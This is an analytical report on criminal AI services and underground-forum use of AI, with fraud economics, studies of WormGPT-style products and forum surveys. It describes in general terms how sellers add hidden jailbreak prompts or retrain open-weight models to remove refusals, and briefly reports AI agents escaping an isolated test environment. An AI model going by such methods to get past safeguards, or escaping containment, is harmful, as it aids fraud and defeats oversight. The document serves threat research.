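A product can make fraud more profitable without making it more persuasive. A simple formula for the fraudster's profit shows how:

profit = N × (p × g − c) − F

N is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed, g the gain from each success, c the cost of each attempt and F the subscription fee. The average gain per attempt is p × g. As long as this exceeds c, each further attempt adds to the profit.

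Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 messages in a month and two succeed, bringing in $300 each. Without an AI service, each message costs $0.50, mostly for the writer's time, so the profit is $100. A service that costs $50 a month and cuts the cost per message to $0.10 raises the profit to $450, even though the messages deceive no more people.

In this case the two victims lose $600 between them, no more than they did without the service, but the fraudster keeps more of it. The harm grows when he uses the savings to send more messages. If he still spends $500 in total, he can pay for the subscription and 4,500 messages.

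| | Without the service | With the service, same number of messages | With the service, same spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Victims | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Victims' losses | $600 | $600 | $2,700 |
| Fraudster's costs | $500 | $150 | $500 |
| Profit | $100 | $450 | $2,200 |

This fits Grigory Pozdeev's assessment that many AI-assisted attacks are primitive and that the danger lies in their number. Tretyak reports that Pozdeev linked the demand to simple schemes that make money quickly, such as forged documents, scam calls and phishing. In the example, a fraudster without the service loses money if fewer than one message in 600 succeeds. If he uses the service and sends 1,000 messages, he makes a profit as long as more than one in 2,000 succeeds. This makes cruder messages and less promising targets worth trying, so people and companies receive more fraud attempts.

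Under the formula, whether a subscription is worth its fee depends partly on how many messages the buyer sends. The service saves $0.40 per message, so the buyer recovers a $50 fee after 125 messages and a $990 fee after 2,475. Somebody who sends a few dozen messages a month would lose money even on the cheaper one. An expensive product could still make sense for a small number of attempts if it raised the success rate or the gain, as a live deepfake might in a fraud against a company's finance department.

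The numbers are invented, and real success rates may fall as messages multiply, because filters get better at recognising them, people become more suspicious and the fraudster runs out of good targets. If the success rate halved at 4,500 messages, his profit would be $850 instead of $2,200. That is still more than he would make from 1,000 messages at the original rate, but sending even more would help him less and less.

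Fraudsters also have to collect the money. If banks freeze each account after the first complaint, a fraudster who goes from two victims to nine may need nine accounts instead of two. Cheaper messages could therefore increase demand for accounts, and so for deepfakes that get past identity checks.

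## What is inside these products, and do they work?

Rapid7 found that most criminal AI services rely on models that somebody else built. Training a capable language model from scratch costs far more than a forum seller is likely to earn from subscriptions. The seller instead takes an existing model and adds a name, a payment page and some way to stop it from refusing requests. Researchers who tested these products mostly got poor malware from them, but writing a convincing letter for a fraud is a much easier task for a model.

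### Two ways to make a dark model

One way is to build what engineers call a wrapper, a disguised interface in front of a public model. The customer types a request on the seller's website or in a Telegram bot. The seller's software adds a hidden jailbreak prompt and forwards both to a company such as OpenAI, through an account the seller pays for or has stolen. The answer comes back under the seller's brand, and the customer may never learn which model produced it.

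The other way is to start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on examples of answers that comply with such requests can largely undo this. Some developers publish free versions altered in this way and call them "uncensored", so a seller only has to run one on his own or rented computers and charge for access.

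A wrapper can give customers a stronger model, but the model's provider can close the seller's account or make the next version resist the jailbreak. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies, and only the seller sees the requests. But the seller has to pay for the computers that run it, and open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

Customers see much the same chat window in both cases. Researchers have to examine the source code, network traffic or answers to find out what is behind it.

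### The first products, in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. The researchers used 145 keywords related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings, about one in 530, offered a malicious service built on a language model, and one seller had placed 11 of them. The 25 listings advertised 14 services in total.

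The researchers bought seven of the 14 services and got two more as free samples. One seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised to email access after a cryptocurrency payment, but sent nothing after the researchers paid. The tests therefore cover only products that sellers delivered, which probably makes the market look better than it was.

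Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of the nine services. For three of these, they trained a program to recognise a model by its answers, using about 15,000 examples from six candidate models. Six of the seven ran on OpenAI's models and one on an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The other two of the nine relied on jailbreak prompts.

Three of the services were wrappers around older OpenAI models that answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. They stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

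The researchers tested every service with 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, making each request three times. The table groups the results by what each service ran on.

| What the service ran on | Services | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Phishing pages that displayed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older OpenAI models, no jailbreak | 3 | 52–65% | 87–100% | 13–33% |
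| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 3 | 5–67% | 0–50% | 13–100% |
| Altered Llama 2 | 1 | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts, model not identified | 2 | 11–29% | 0–27% | 13% |

Code compiles if a computer can turn it into a program, even if the program doesn't do what the customer wanted. An email counted as readable if it had the form of an email and its language was simple enough for a wide audience. The four services whose models did not refuse such requests all wrote readable emails at least 87% of the time, but they did much worse with code. Each email percentage comes from only 15 answers, so small differences between services mean little. The more expensive services were not reliably better than the cheaper ones.

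The services did worst when asked to exploit a specific flaw. Lin and colleagues requested programs to exploit two known flaws in a real piece of software. They received 50, of which 22 compiled, but none of those worked. Sixteen only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. In a wider set of 39 programs, seven worked against training software that was deliberately insecure, so some services could produce a simple attack but not the specific one requested.

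Models have become much better since 2023, so these percentages don't show what a dark model can do now, but later tests can use them as a baseline.

### BI.ZONE's tests in 2026

BI.ZONE's study of criminal uses of AI came out in Russian on 5 June 2026, when CNews carried it, and in English on 23 June. It found that, of some 7,400 posts, 77% (roughly 5,700) were about jailbreaking public models, about 22% (roughly 1,600) were about uncensored models, and about 1% (roughly 70) were about using AI throughout an attack.

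Posts about jailbreaks peaked in December 2025 and January 2026. BI.ZONE attributes this to the release of new public models, including Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which forum members wanted to use for crime. Jailbreaking attracts people with little technical skill because it promises quick results. BI.ZONE says it is ineffective because the resulting code usually contains errors and won't run. A skilled programmer can still assemble something that works from the pieces.

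About 30% of the uncensored models were public models with a jailbreak prompt already installed. The other 70% were open-weight models that somebody had trained further to produce malicious content freely. In 2023, OpenAI's models were behind six of the seven services that Lin and colleagues could identify. Sellers may have moved towards models that no provider can switch off, but seven services are a small sample, and BI.ZONE's group also includes models that people share for free. Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT moved in the opposite direction, from standalone models to basic wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones.

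BI.ZONE also tested the most popular uncensored models, and none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well structured, but their critical parts were broken or worked only partly, and the worst did not run. Oleg Skulkin, who heads threat intelligence at BI.ZONE, concluded that these models can speed up routine work for experienced attackers but can't make up for a beginner's lack of expertise.

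BI.ZONE's finding is a serious objection to RED Security's claim that ready-made services greatly reduce the skill a criminal needs, at least for writing malicious software. Rapid7, by contrast, says that beginners and experienced criminals alike use today's WormGPT variants to generate working attack scripts quickly. Both findings could be true if the scripts are short or if an expert repairs them. But Rapid7 is describing how criminals use such tools in general, while BI.ZONE's own specialists tried them, so BI.ZONE's finding is better evidence of what a beginner would get.

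Criminals seem to have noticed the problem too. BI.ZONE found that some malware developers had stopped relying on AI to write their code, and that human authorship was becoming a selling point. Others were looking for specialists to train models on the source code of existing malware, presumably because the available models weren't good enough.

The forums also offered systems that were supposed to automate a whole attack. Most used open-source platforms for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. These systems could plan an attack step by step, but the steps didn't always work, and the attack was likely to fail unless the operator understood the output well enough to continue by hand.

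### Inside a service called WormGPT

Positive Technologies had the leaked source code of one service for its December 2026 study with ITMO University, so it could compare the program with its advertisement, whereas outside testers can only judge a product's answers. CNews identified the service as WormGPT and its underlying model as Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

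The seller had advertised automatic port scanning, which checks a computer for services that accept outside connections, and the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their form but keep their function. SecurityLab explains that this makes the viruses harder for security software to recognise by their known features. The seller had made up both functions. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) ("Ordinary Neural Networks Sold on the Darknet as 'Hacking AI' for $60–700") reports that the model prepared its answers from publicly available articles about cybersecurity.

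A hidden instruction told the model to act as an AI without restrictions. Such an instruction can change the tone of the answers and perhaps prevent some refusals, but it can't add a port scanner to the product if nobody has written one. The product also combined the two ways of making a dark model, since the seller used an open-weight model but controlled it with the kind of instruction found in a wrapper.

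Only about one registered user in 20 had paid, so treating every registration as a paying customer would have overstated the number of customers about twentyfold. Skulkin told CNews that the main customers for services like this are beginners, who are also the least able to tell a working virus generator from a chatbot that only talks about viruses.

### How WormGPT became a generic name

The WormGPT that Positive Technologies examined cannot be the original. That service appeared in July 2023, and according to Rapid7 its creator shut it down in August after intense attention from the media and law enforcement. Mistral didn't release Mistral-7B until late September. Someone must have built the leaked service later and reused the name.

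The original made money for a short time. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that it used and counted 84 incoming payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Some of that money arrived after the date Rapid7 gives for the closure. The sales page was still online in June 2024. It is unclear whether buyers received anything, since the researchers paid and received nothing.

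Rapid7 describes WormGPT as practically a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. The market is full of copies, including "WormGPT v4" and various Telegram bots. The modern variants Rapid7 analysed shared no code with the original, and many were simple wrappers around commercial access to models such as xAI's Grok or Mistral's Mixtral.

News reports made the name famous in 2023, so a new seller who uses it gets free advertising. Buyers usually can't inspect the product before paying, and a familiar name may seem safer. The original creator can't realistically sue. If customers complain, the seller can start again under another name, which is why Rapid7 considers most labels that end in "GPT" disposable.

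Reports about WormGPT therefore need a date and, ideally, the name of the underlying model. One service ran on Mistral-7B, but others with the same name may use different models, so a bad result for one may not apply to the rest. The number of posts mentioning WormGPT could also rise for years even if no single product lasted.

### Does poor malware mean a harmless product?

These products could still do a lot of damage, because most of the evidence that they work badly concerns code, and fraudsters mostly need text.

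An error does more damage in code than in a letter. If a program has 20 essential parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole program works only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), assuming the errors are independent. A 20-sentence letter with one clumsy sentence is still usable, and a beginner can spot that sentence and rewrite it. But a beginner who can't program won't know why the code failed.

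The 2023 results fit this. One model wrote readable phishing emails in 87% of its answers but produced code that compiled in only 21%. A dark model could therefore fail every malware test and still write the text for the hypothetical fraud against the accountant.

The AI services' phishing was readable, but in 2023 it deceived people less often than phishing that criminals had made themselves. Lin and colleagues showed emails and websites to 83 adults in the United States and asked which were phishing. Participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails from the AI services, compared with 69% of those written before such models were available. They also mistook 37% of genuine emails for phishing. For websites, they recognised 73% of the AI-made fakes and 58% of the older ones.

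The difference probably had more to do with the approach than with the writing. About 77% of the AI emails urgently demanded something such as account details, compared with 30% of the older emails, and this urgency made many participants suspicious. Most of the other older emails invited the recipient to reply, call or open an attachment, which gave the fraudster a way to continue the conversation. A fraudster who knows this can ask the AI for a calmer email. The study's percentages don't show how many people would fall for these messages in everyday life, because participants knew they were looking for phishing and weren't shown sender addresses or web addresses, which often give a fake away.

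A better reason to doubt that dark models add much harm is that an ordinary chatbot can do much of the same work, such as writing a polite letter about an unpaid invoice. A customer may therefore use a dark model to commit a successful fraud and still have wasted the subscription fee. In that case, the harm comes from what language models in general can do.

Not all AI-assisted malware is poor. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) ("AI Security, 2026 Edition") describes an attacker who used AI agents through a mainstream commercial coding assistant to develop malware in May 2026 and later deployed ransomware. The attacker evidently knew how to direct and test the agents' work.

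### The gap between forum products and frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading laboratories, can now carry out an attack autonomously, although BI.ZONE stated in June that even the most advanced AI models could not.

On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published the results of testing three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The models had to find a route into the network and exploit it without human help. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's security design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The two Astra models solved the network, the institute's hardest to date, according to its announcement.

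Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The forum systems that BI.ZONE examined in June tended to break down unless a knowledgeable operator stepped in.

The test shows that a model can complete a long attack by itself, which BI.ZONE had considered out of reach. As Thesis9 points out, it doesn't show that someone with the public version of the model could break into a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network or trying to push the intruder out, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports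 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Some evidence also comes from real-world cases. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks and found autonomous or nearly autonomous action in five. According to Kommersant, these included criminal operations, legal searches for vulnerabilities, and tests in which AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and compromised real systems. The five cases are too few and too varied to show much about how often criminals manage this, but they confirm that it can happen on real networks.

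BI.ZONE's statement may still be true of the products on shadow forums. A service that runs on Mistral-7B is about three years behind GPT-6.2 Astra, whatever its advertisement promises. People who buy access to a dark model don't get the abilities seen in the institute's test.

### How soon could downloadable models catch up?

The gap may not last. SecurityLab reports an estimate by Positive Technologies and ITMO that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after five to 13 months. If this held for Zero Energy, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between May 2027 and January 2028, counting from the date of the institute's report. The date could be slightly earlier, because GPT-6.2 Astra existed before the report.

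The safeguards would then matter much less, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing and run it where no provider can monitor the requests. The institute had to switch off the safeguards for its test, so the test resembles the use of an altered open-weight model more than normal use of GPT-6.2 Astra.

But the estimate could easily be too short. Common tests of hacking ability have become too easy for the best models, which solve 93–100% of the tasks in Cybench, drawn from professional security competitions, and 91–97% of those in CyberGym, which asks AI agents to reproduce real software flaws. Once the best closed model scores close to 100%, an open-weight model can match it on the test and still be far behind on something as difficult as Zero Energy. Developers may also decide not to publish the weights of a model that can break into networks.

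Meanwhile, the closed models will keep improving. The same study forecasts that by December 2027, AI agents will be able to carry out offensive tasks that would take a human expert about 48 hours, or about 24 hours if progress slows and 80 if it accelerates. If open-weight models lag by five to 13 months, they would reach the same level between May 2028 and January 2029.

Ashot Oganesyan, the expert whom Life.ru cited, offered hardware that can run AI on ordinary personal devices as one reason for the growth in packaged products. How far this goes depends mainly on memory. A rough rule is:

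memory needed ≈ number of parameters × memory per parameter

Mistral-7B has about 7 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they need about 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the releases that forum members discussed last winter, has about 670 billion parameters. At the same compression it would need about 335 gigabytes, far more than almost any home computer has. Oganesyan's point therefore applies to small models, which are good enough for many fraudulent messages but not for an attack like the one on Zero Energy. Small models will improve too, but they lag behind large downloadable models, which already lag behind closed ones.

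A seller can run a large model on rented servers and charge for access through a website, so the buyer needs nothing more powerful than a phone. The first downloadable model that can attack a well-defended network could therefore appear on shadow forums as a subscription long before it can run on a laptop.

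## Do other studies of the underground find the same growth, and do criminals use these tools?

Several security companies report steep growth in criminal interest in AI, but none counted advertisements for ready-made AI services, so none directly confirms the tripling that RED Security found. Two academic teams studied forum members' discussions rather than sellers' advertisements. They found a great deal of interest in AI, but little sign that products made for criminals help their buyers.

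### What other companies counted

The figure closest to RED Security's comes from the threat intelligence company KELA, which found that mentions of malicious AI tools on forums and Telegram channels tripled in 2024, while discussions of jailbreaks rose 52% (SiliconANGLE, *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024*, 2025). Mentions can multiply more easily than advertisements, because one advertisement with 30 replies naming the product could count as 31 mentions. The article doesn't give the number of mentions for either year, so the count may have been very small before it tripled.

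Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports a similar figure from another company, Resecurity, which says "mentions and use" of malicious AI tools on forums rose by over 200% "in 2024-2025". Resecurity gives no starting number or method, and a count of posts can't measure use. The figure and wording are so close to KELA's that both may come from the same count, in which case they aren't independent evidence.

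Resecurity's own observations concern DIG AI, a dark model it discovered in September 2025. Visitors could reach it through Tor without an account, and its maker claimed that it ran on a ChatGPT model. Resecurity considered its output good enough for practical use, while BI.ZONE rated the models it tested in 2026 less favorably. Resecurity also reported that use of DIG AI rose in the last quarter of 2025, but gave no user numbers.

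Group-IB published yearly totals, which makes its growth figure much easier to check. It counted shadow-forum threads with an AI keyword in the title, and the replies to them.

| Year | New threads | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,017 | 24,872 |
| 2020 | 6,021 | 29,190 |
| 2021 | 3,757 | 23,390 |
| 2022 | 4,592 | 43,516 |
| 2023 | 24,084 | 315,650 |
| 2024 | 26,134 | 279,105 |
| 2025 | 23,621 | 298,231 |

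Group-IB's headline figure is a 371% rise in new threads between 2019 and 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but the whole rise came in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and the 2025 total was 2% lower than the 2023 total. Some of Group-IB's other counts stop in September 2025. If this one does too, the full-year total at the same pace would be about 31,500 threads, which is a fifth more than in 2024 but far less than a tripling. Group-IB's press release also gives a 1,199% rise in replies, but the table shows a rise of 1,099%. The 2025 total was 1,199% of the 2019 total, so the rise is 100 percentage points smaller.

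KELA found that mentions of malicious AI tools tripled in 2024, while Group-IB found that the number of threads about AI rose only 9%. Both can be right, because malicious tools are a small part of what forum members say about AI. For the same reason, the advertisements for ready-made services that RED Security counted could triple even if general discussion of AI stayed flat.

One of Group-IB's smaller counts is closer to RED Security's subject, and reposting doesn't inflate it. Among posts that mentioned both deepfakes and identity checks, the company counted the different usernames offering deepfake services. It found seven in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and estimated 76 for 2025. The number therefore more than tripled in 2024, and growth then slowed to about 52%. The 2025 estimate extrapolates from the 53 usernames found by September, and may be slightly high because some of the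 sellers who posted later that year would already have been counted.

In another of its series, the growth rate depends heavily on which quarters are compared. Posts about using AI to abuse APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data, rose 176% between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, from 778 to 2,146. By the third quarter they had fallen to 1,050, 81% more than a year earlier.

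Radware instead measured the browsing habits of people who visit the forums, using January 2026 estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic analysis company. About 48% of visitors to Cracked, a forum for breaking into online accounts, also visited ChatGPT on the same day. The share was about 12% at BreachForums, where members trade leaked databases. At Lolz, a Russian-language forum, 11% visited DeepSeek.

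Radware's estimates show that many forum visitors use AI, but not what they use it for. Radware concludes that members of Cracked use AI to write attack tools, while data traders have less need for it. But about a third of the visitors were between 18 and 24, and some may have opened ChatGPT for homework or a job. Radware also doesn't compare these visitors with those of, say, a legal programming forum.

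Its examination of 12 websites run by forum members is more informative. Eight had signs of AI-written code. One site contained a link to the AI service that had built it, and another had a line of code that broke off halfway through a web address, as can happen when a model reaches its output limit. Human programmers leave some of the other signs too, so eight is only an estimate. But at least some of these sellers had clearly used a legal AI product to build an ordinary website.

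### What forum members tell one another

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines criminals' conversations to find out whether AI helps them. The conversations come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years.

They searched it for 13 keywords, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). If any post matched, they collected the whole thread. They then removed threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. That left 97,895 threads, the latest from 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, since the keywords included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

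A program then grouped threads with similar content into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. These counts are too low, because the program couldn't assign every thread to a topic. As a check, the researchers looked at six boards devoted to AI, where the program left 44% of threads without a topic.

The researchers' main evidence comes from reading 3,203 threads, of which 600 were randomly sampled and 2,603 were picked out by a language model as discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the model's selection was mostly about coding and by itself would have hidden the more common uses of AI, in small frauds and schemes for making money online.

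### Two scenarios for criminal AI

Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. They call the more extreme one the Stand-Alone Complex, after the animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, take over much of a criminal group's work. One person could then buy a "gang in a box" and live off the income. People would still have to maintain the system and compete with rivals for victims and infected computers.

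In the milder scenario, Vibercrime, criminals adopt AI piecemeal and the trade stays organised as it is now. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster, although they have to check what the AI writes. More beginners can get started, and they fill the market with unreliable software they don't understand.

The researchers found elements of both, in a much duller form. AI had done little to help beginners, so in that respect reality fell short even of Vibercrime. This was partly because cybercrime-as-a-service had already lowered the barrier to entry. A beginner who can download a working script for free gains little from asking a chatbot to write a new one. This is a stronger objection to RED Security's claim about falling skill requirements than the poor quality of the products, since it would still apply if the products improved.

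Sellers advertised new dark models on most of the major forums until late 2024. Members rarely discussed whether these products helped them. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of crime, or posted a model's answers to show that it would discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. People who had tried one often complained that it couldn't produce usable code without an expert's help. After one well-known product closed, its apparent developers wrote that anyone could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

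Discussion of dark models declined from early 2024, which is hard to reconcile with KELA's report that mentions of malicious AI tools tripled that year. Telegram may explain the difference, since KELA monitors its channels, while Hughes and colleagues sampled forums and acknowledge that some criminal communities may have moved to messaging apps. KELA's count may also include sellers' repeated advertisements, which would outweigh a fall in conversation.

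*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a smaller study of more than 160 forum conversations, had similar findings about use. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary, forum members were mostly trying to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools, with very little successful use of dark models. Help Net Security reports that three names, WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT, made up 60% of the study's mentions of criminal AI products.

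### Where AI has made a difference

According to Hughes and colleagues, AI has had the most effect on schemes that were already automated and earn very little per attempt. Forum members fill websites with generated articles to earn ad revenue, run many social media bots, and produce e-books that might bring in a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers generate pictures and messages for invented people.

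AI also helps these operators hide their automation. Platforms look for repeated text and regular timing, and a language model can give every bot different wording. Somebody still has to introduce the content slowly, edit it and watch for bans. One member who sold online companionship with an invented person described answering suspicious customers with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, a live deepfake. He had first paid for a computer and software, so even this scheme needed money and setup before it worked.

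The same technology has damaged some of these businesses. Operators of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance scammers said that lonely people were turning to chatbots and that potential victims had become more suspicious of generated messages, so some members advised using a real person and charging more.

The study provides much less evidence about fraud against companies, such as the false director in the invented example of the accountant. Forum members mostly discussed such voice cloning and deepfakes by sharing news reports. Hughes and colleagues suspect that any serious use is confined to more professional groups, which don't discuss their work on open forums. Their findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that dark models have transformed the low-level trade, but hardly any evidence against the use of deepfakes in large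 frauds.

### Mainstream products and safeguards

Forum members usually prefer mainstream AI products. The Qldr's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online* reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found ChatGPT was by far the most discussed AI tool on hacking forums, followed by Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. Hughes and colleagues also found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, partly because members kept reaching the limits on free or cheap plans.

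The companies' safeguards seem to hinder these users. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the main American models had become hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Many considered DeepSeek easier to jailbreak, which is consistent with the demand for DeepSeek jailbreaks in RED Security's second study. Others turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which last longer, but members found these models slower and less capable.

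Hughes and colleagues argue that a safeguard can be useful even if people can get around it. The extra time and cost may not stop a determined attacker, but they can make a barely profitable scheme not worth running. The researchers suggest tracking what sellers charge to get around safeguards. In 2023, one seller asked $1 for a fake nude image of a real woman. If a public model will make such images for anyone, nobody needs to pay a specialist, and the harm can spread much further.

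This evidence relies on what members post, and someone who finds a reliable jailbreak has a good reason not to share it, since the AI company might then block it. The complaints show that ordinary members struggle with safeguards, but skilled members may get past them more often than the posts suggest.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. They found that forum members began to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January, as legitimate programmers had. They also found more offers and requests for AI-related services, including removing the watermarks that AI companies put on generated images, and more scams in which sellers took money for access to Claude that they didn't have.

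AI use had spread faster than success with it. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and people often posted that they had finished a program with AI but couldn't make money from it. Members also discussed AI agents, mostly for routine administration and running bots.

The extended sample contains 175,290 threads, 77,395 more than the original. Hughes and colleagues don't present this increase as growth. The later sample may include forums or older threads that the earlier one lacked, and many of the extra threads may have matched only a word such as "model". If the researchers had collected both samples in exactly the same way, new threads would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000, which would be the best independent support for growth on the scale RED Security reports.

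The University of Edinburgh announced the research under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. The headline fits dark models and beginners, but it looks dated given the widespread use of Claude since January 2026. It was too strong even for the earlier data, in which spammers and bot operators had already adopted AI.

### AI in the six stages of a fraud

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) asked at which point in the fraud process criminals talk about AI. They studied Dread, an English-language forum much like Reddit that launched on the Tor network in 2018. Its members discuss criminal trade but don't carry out transactions there.

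The team started with Dread's main fraud community and looked at the 20 other communities that its members mentioned most often. They left out general discussion boards, the official channels of criminal marketplaces, and communities with fewer than 100 posts. Nine communities remained, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 50,761 accounts between February 2018 and January 2026.

The researchers assigned each community to one of six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. They then searched for AI events, meaning posts or comments that matched at least one of 32 search expressions. These covered deepfake tools, prompt techniques, AI companies, general models such as ChatGPT, and criminal models such as WormGPT. Some expressions required extra words to avoid false matches. For example, "copilot" counted only with the name of a company that offers it. The team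 also checked samples of the matches.

| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
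| Extraction | money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| Total | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

AI came up about 20 times as often per month after ChatGPT's release as before it. But 62% of all AI events were in the hacking community, and only eight of the 1,102 were in the last two stages, where criminals take the money and launder it. The small size of the communities in those two stages doesn't explain the low count, because there would have been about 25 events if their members had mentioned AI as often as members in the data, technique and identity stages.

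Members of the laundering community discuss their work at length, and a typical post there drew four comments, more than at any other stage. Yet they almost never mention AI, which fits the earlier point that a language model doesn't find a money mule or move the proceeds.

The result for the identity stage is more surprising. Many of the deepfake advertisements in RED Security's second study were for passing identity checks, but the two Dread communities devoted to forged documents produced just 30 AI events in eight years. Deepfake sellers may work on Telegram or on marketplaces, which the Dread study leaves out, or sellers may be much more interested in deepfakes than buyers are.

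The search expressions probably missed some relevant posts. They included "ChatGPT" and "LLM" but not "AI" alone, so a post saying "I let AI do the letters" wouldn't count. They also included "KYC verification", which fraudsters can discuss without mentioning AI. And an event is only a mention, so a sceptical question about ChatGPT counts as much as a successful fraud with it. With a better list, the large difference between the stages would probably remain, but the exact shares might change.

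Sundriyal and colleagues found that the 8.8% of accounts that took part in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the forum's posts and comments. The number of posts can therefore rise or fall because a few thousand active people post more or less, even if most members behave as before. The 89 accounts that were active in all of the last three stages and at least one earlier stage produced 6.8% of the content.

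The researchers also conclude that the last three stages belong to separate groups of specialists, because their members overlap less than chance would predict. This is doubtful because their prediction appears to depend on how many communities each stage has, not how many members. They predicted 892 shared accounts for execution and extraction, although only 2,065 accounts ever posted in the execution community. If people had joined the two communities independently, about 141 accounts would have been in both, but the actual number was 259. Knowledge of AI tools may therefore reach the people who take and launder money more easily than the study suggests.

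### What sellers claim and what buyers choose

Security company researchers have also read the advertisements and the replies to them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a market where sellers make large claims and some established members doubt them. One seller advertised a new version of Cobalt Strike, an old tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use, with a connection to Claude. Sophos considers the connection mainly a convenience, not a new method of attack. It sees the use of AI in advertisements as partly marketing, which supports the suspicion that some of the growth in AI offers comes from sellers relabelling existing services.

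Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals currently use generative AI in their tools for deceiving people. Since January 2026, it has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists, which suggests that some groups want more than a subscription can provide. It didn't test the products in its examples, so it can't tell which sellers were exaggerating.

Some of the forum members Sophos describes fear that AI will take away paid work such as writing malware and scripts, and others urge people to rely on human skill. Someone who sells handmade malware has a reason to call the AI version useless, so forum members' low opinion of AI is better evidence when they describe what went wrong.

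In *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, the security company ReliaQuest concludes that most criminals want the least restrictive and most reliable model that is good enough for the task and cheap enough to use at scale, rather than the most capable one. It sees a shift towards open-weight models without safeguards, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral. Many criminals seem willing to accept weaker results in return for reliability and control.

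Commercial models still attract buyers who want better results. Some AI companies give vetted security specialists accounts with fewer restrictions, and ReliaQuest found a seller offering such accounts for $140 at first and later up to $600. Another forum member claimed to have paid $500. A copy of WormGPT cost $15 or $50 a month. If these offers were genuine, some buyers would pay far more for a mainstream model with fewer restrictions than for a product designed for crime. ReliaQuest couldn't verify the offers, and they may also be fake, like the Claude resellers.

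ReliaQuest agrees with Hughes and colleagues that safeguards are worthwhile even when they are imperfect, because they push criminals towards weaker models.

### Why the findings differ

The findings differ mostly because RED Security counted what sellers offer, while the academic teams looked for signs that customers benefit. Offers can multiply for some time even if few customers are satisfied. Group-IB estimates that at least three sellers of dark models have more than 1,000 users between them. That is a real market, but it is small compared with the 2.5 million visits that Radware's three forums received in a single month.

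Criminals may also use AI without posting about it. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that in the first half of 2026 criminals became able to run altered models on their own computers, so they no longer needed to consult developers or buy access on public forums. Sophos also thinks that some are experimenting quietly. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a technique works, forum members normally start selling guides, tools and support for it, and that they found no such trade for most kinds of cybercrime.

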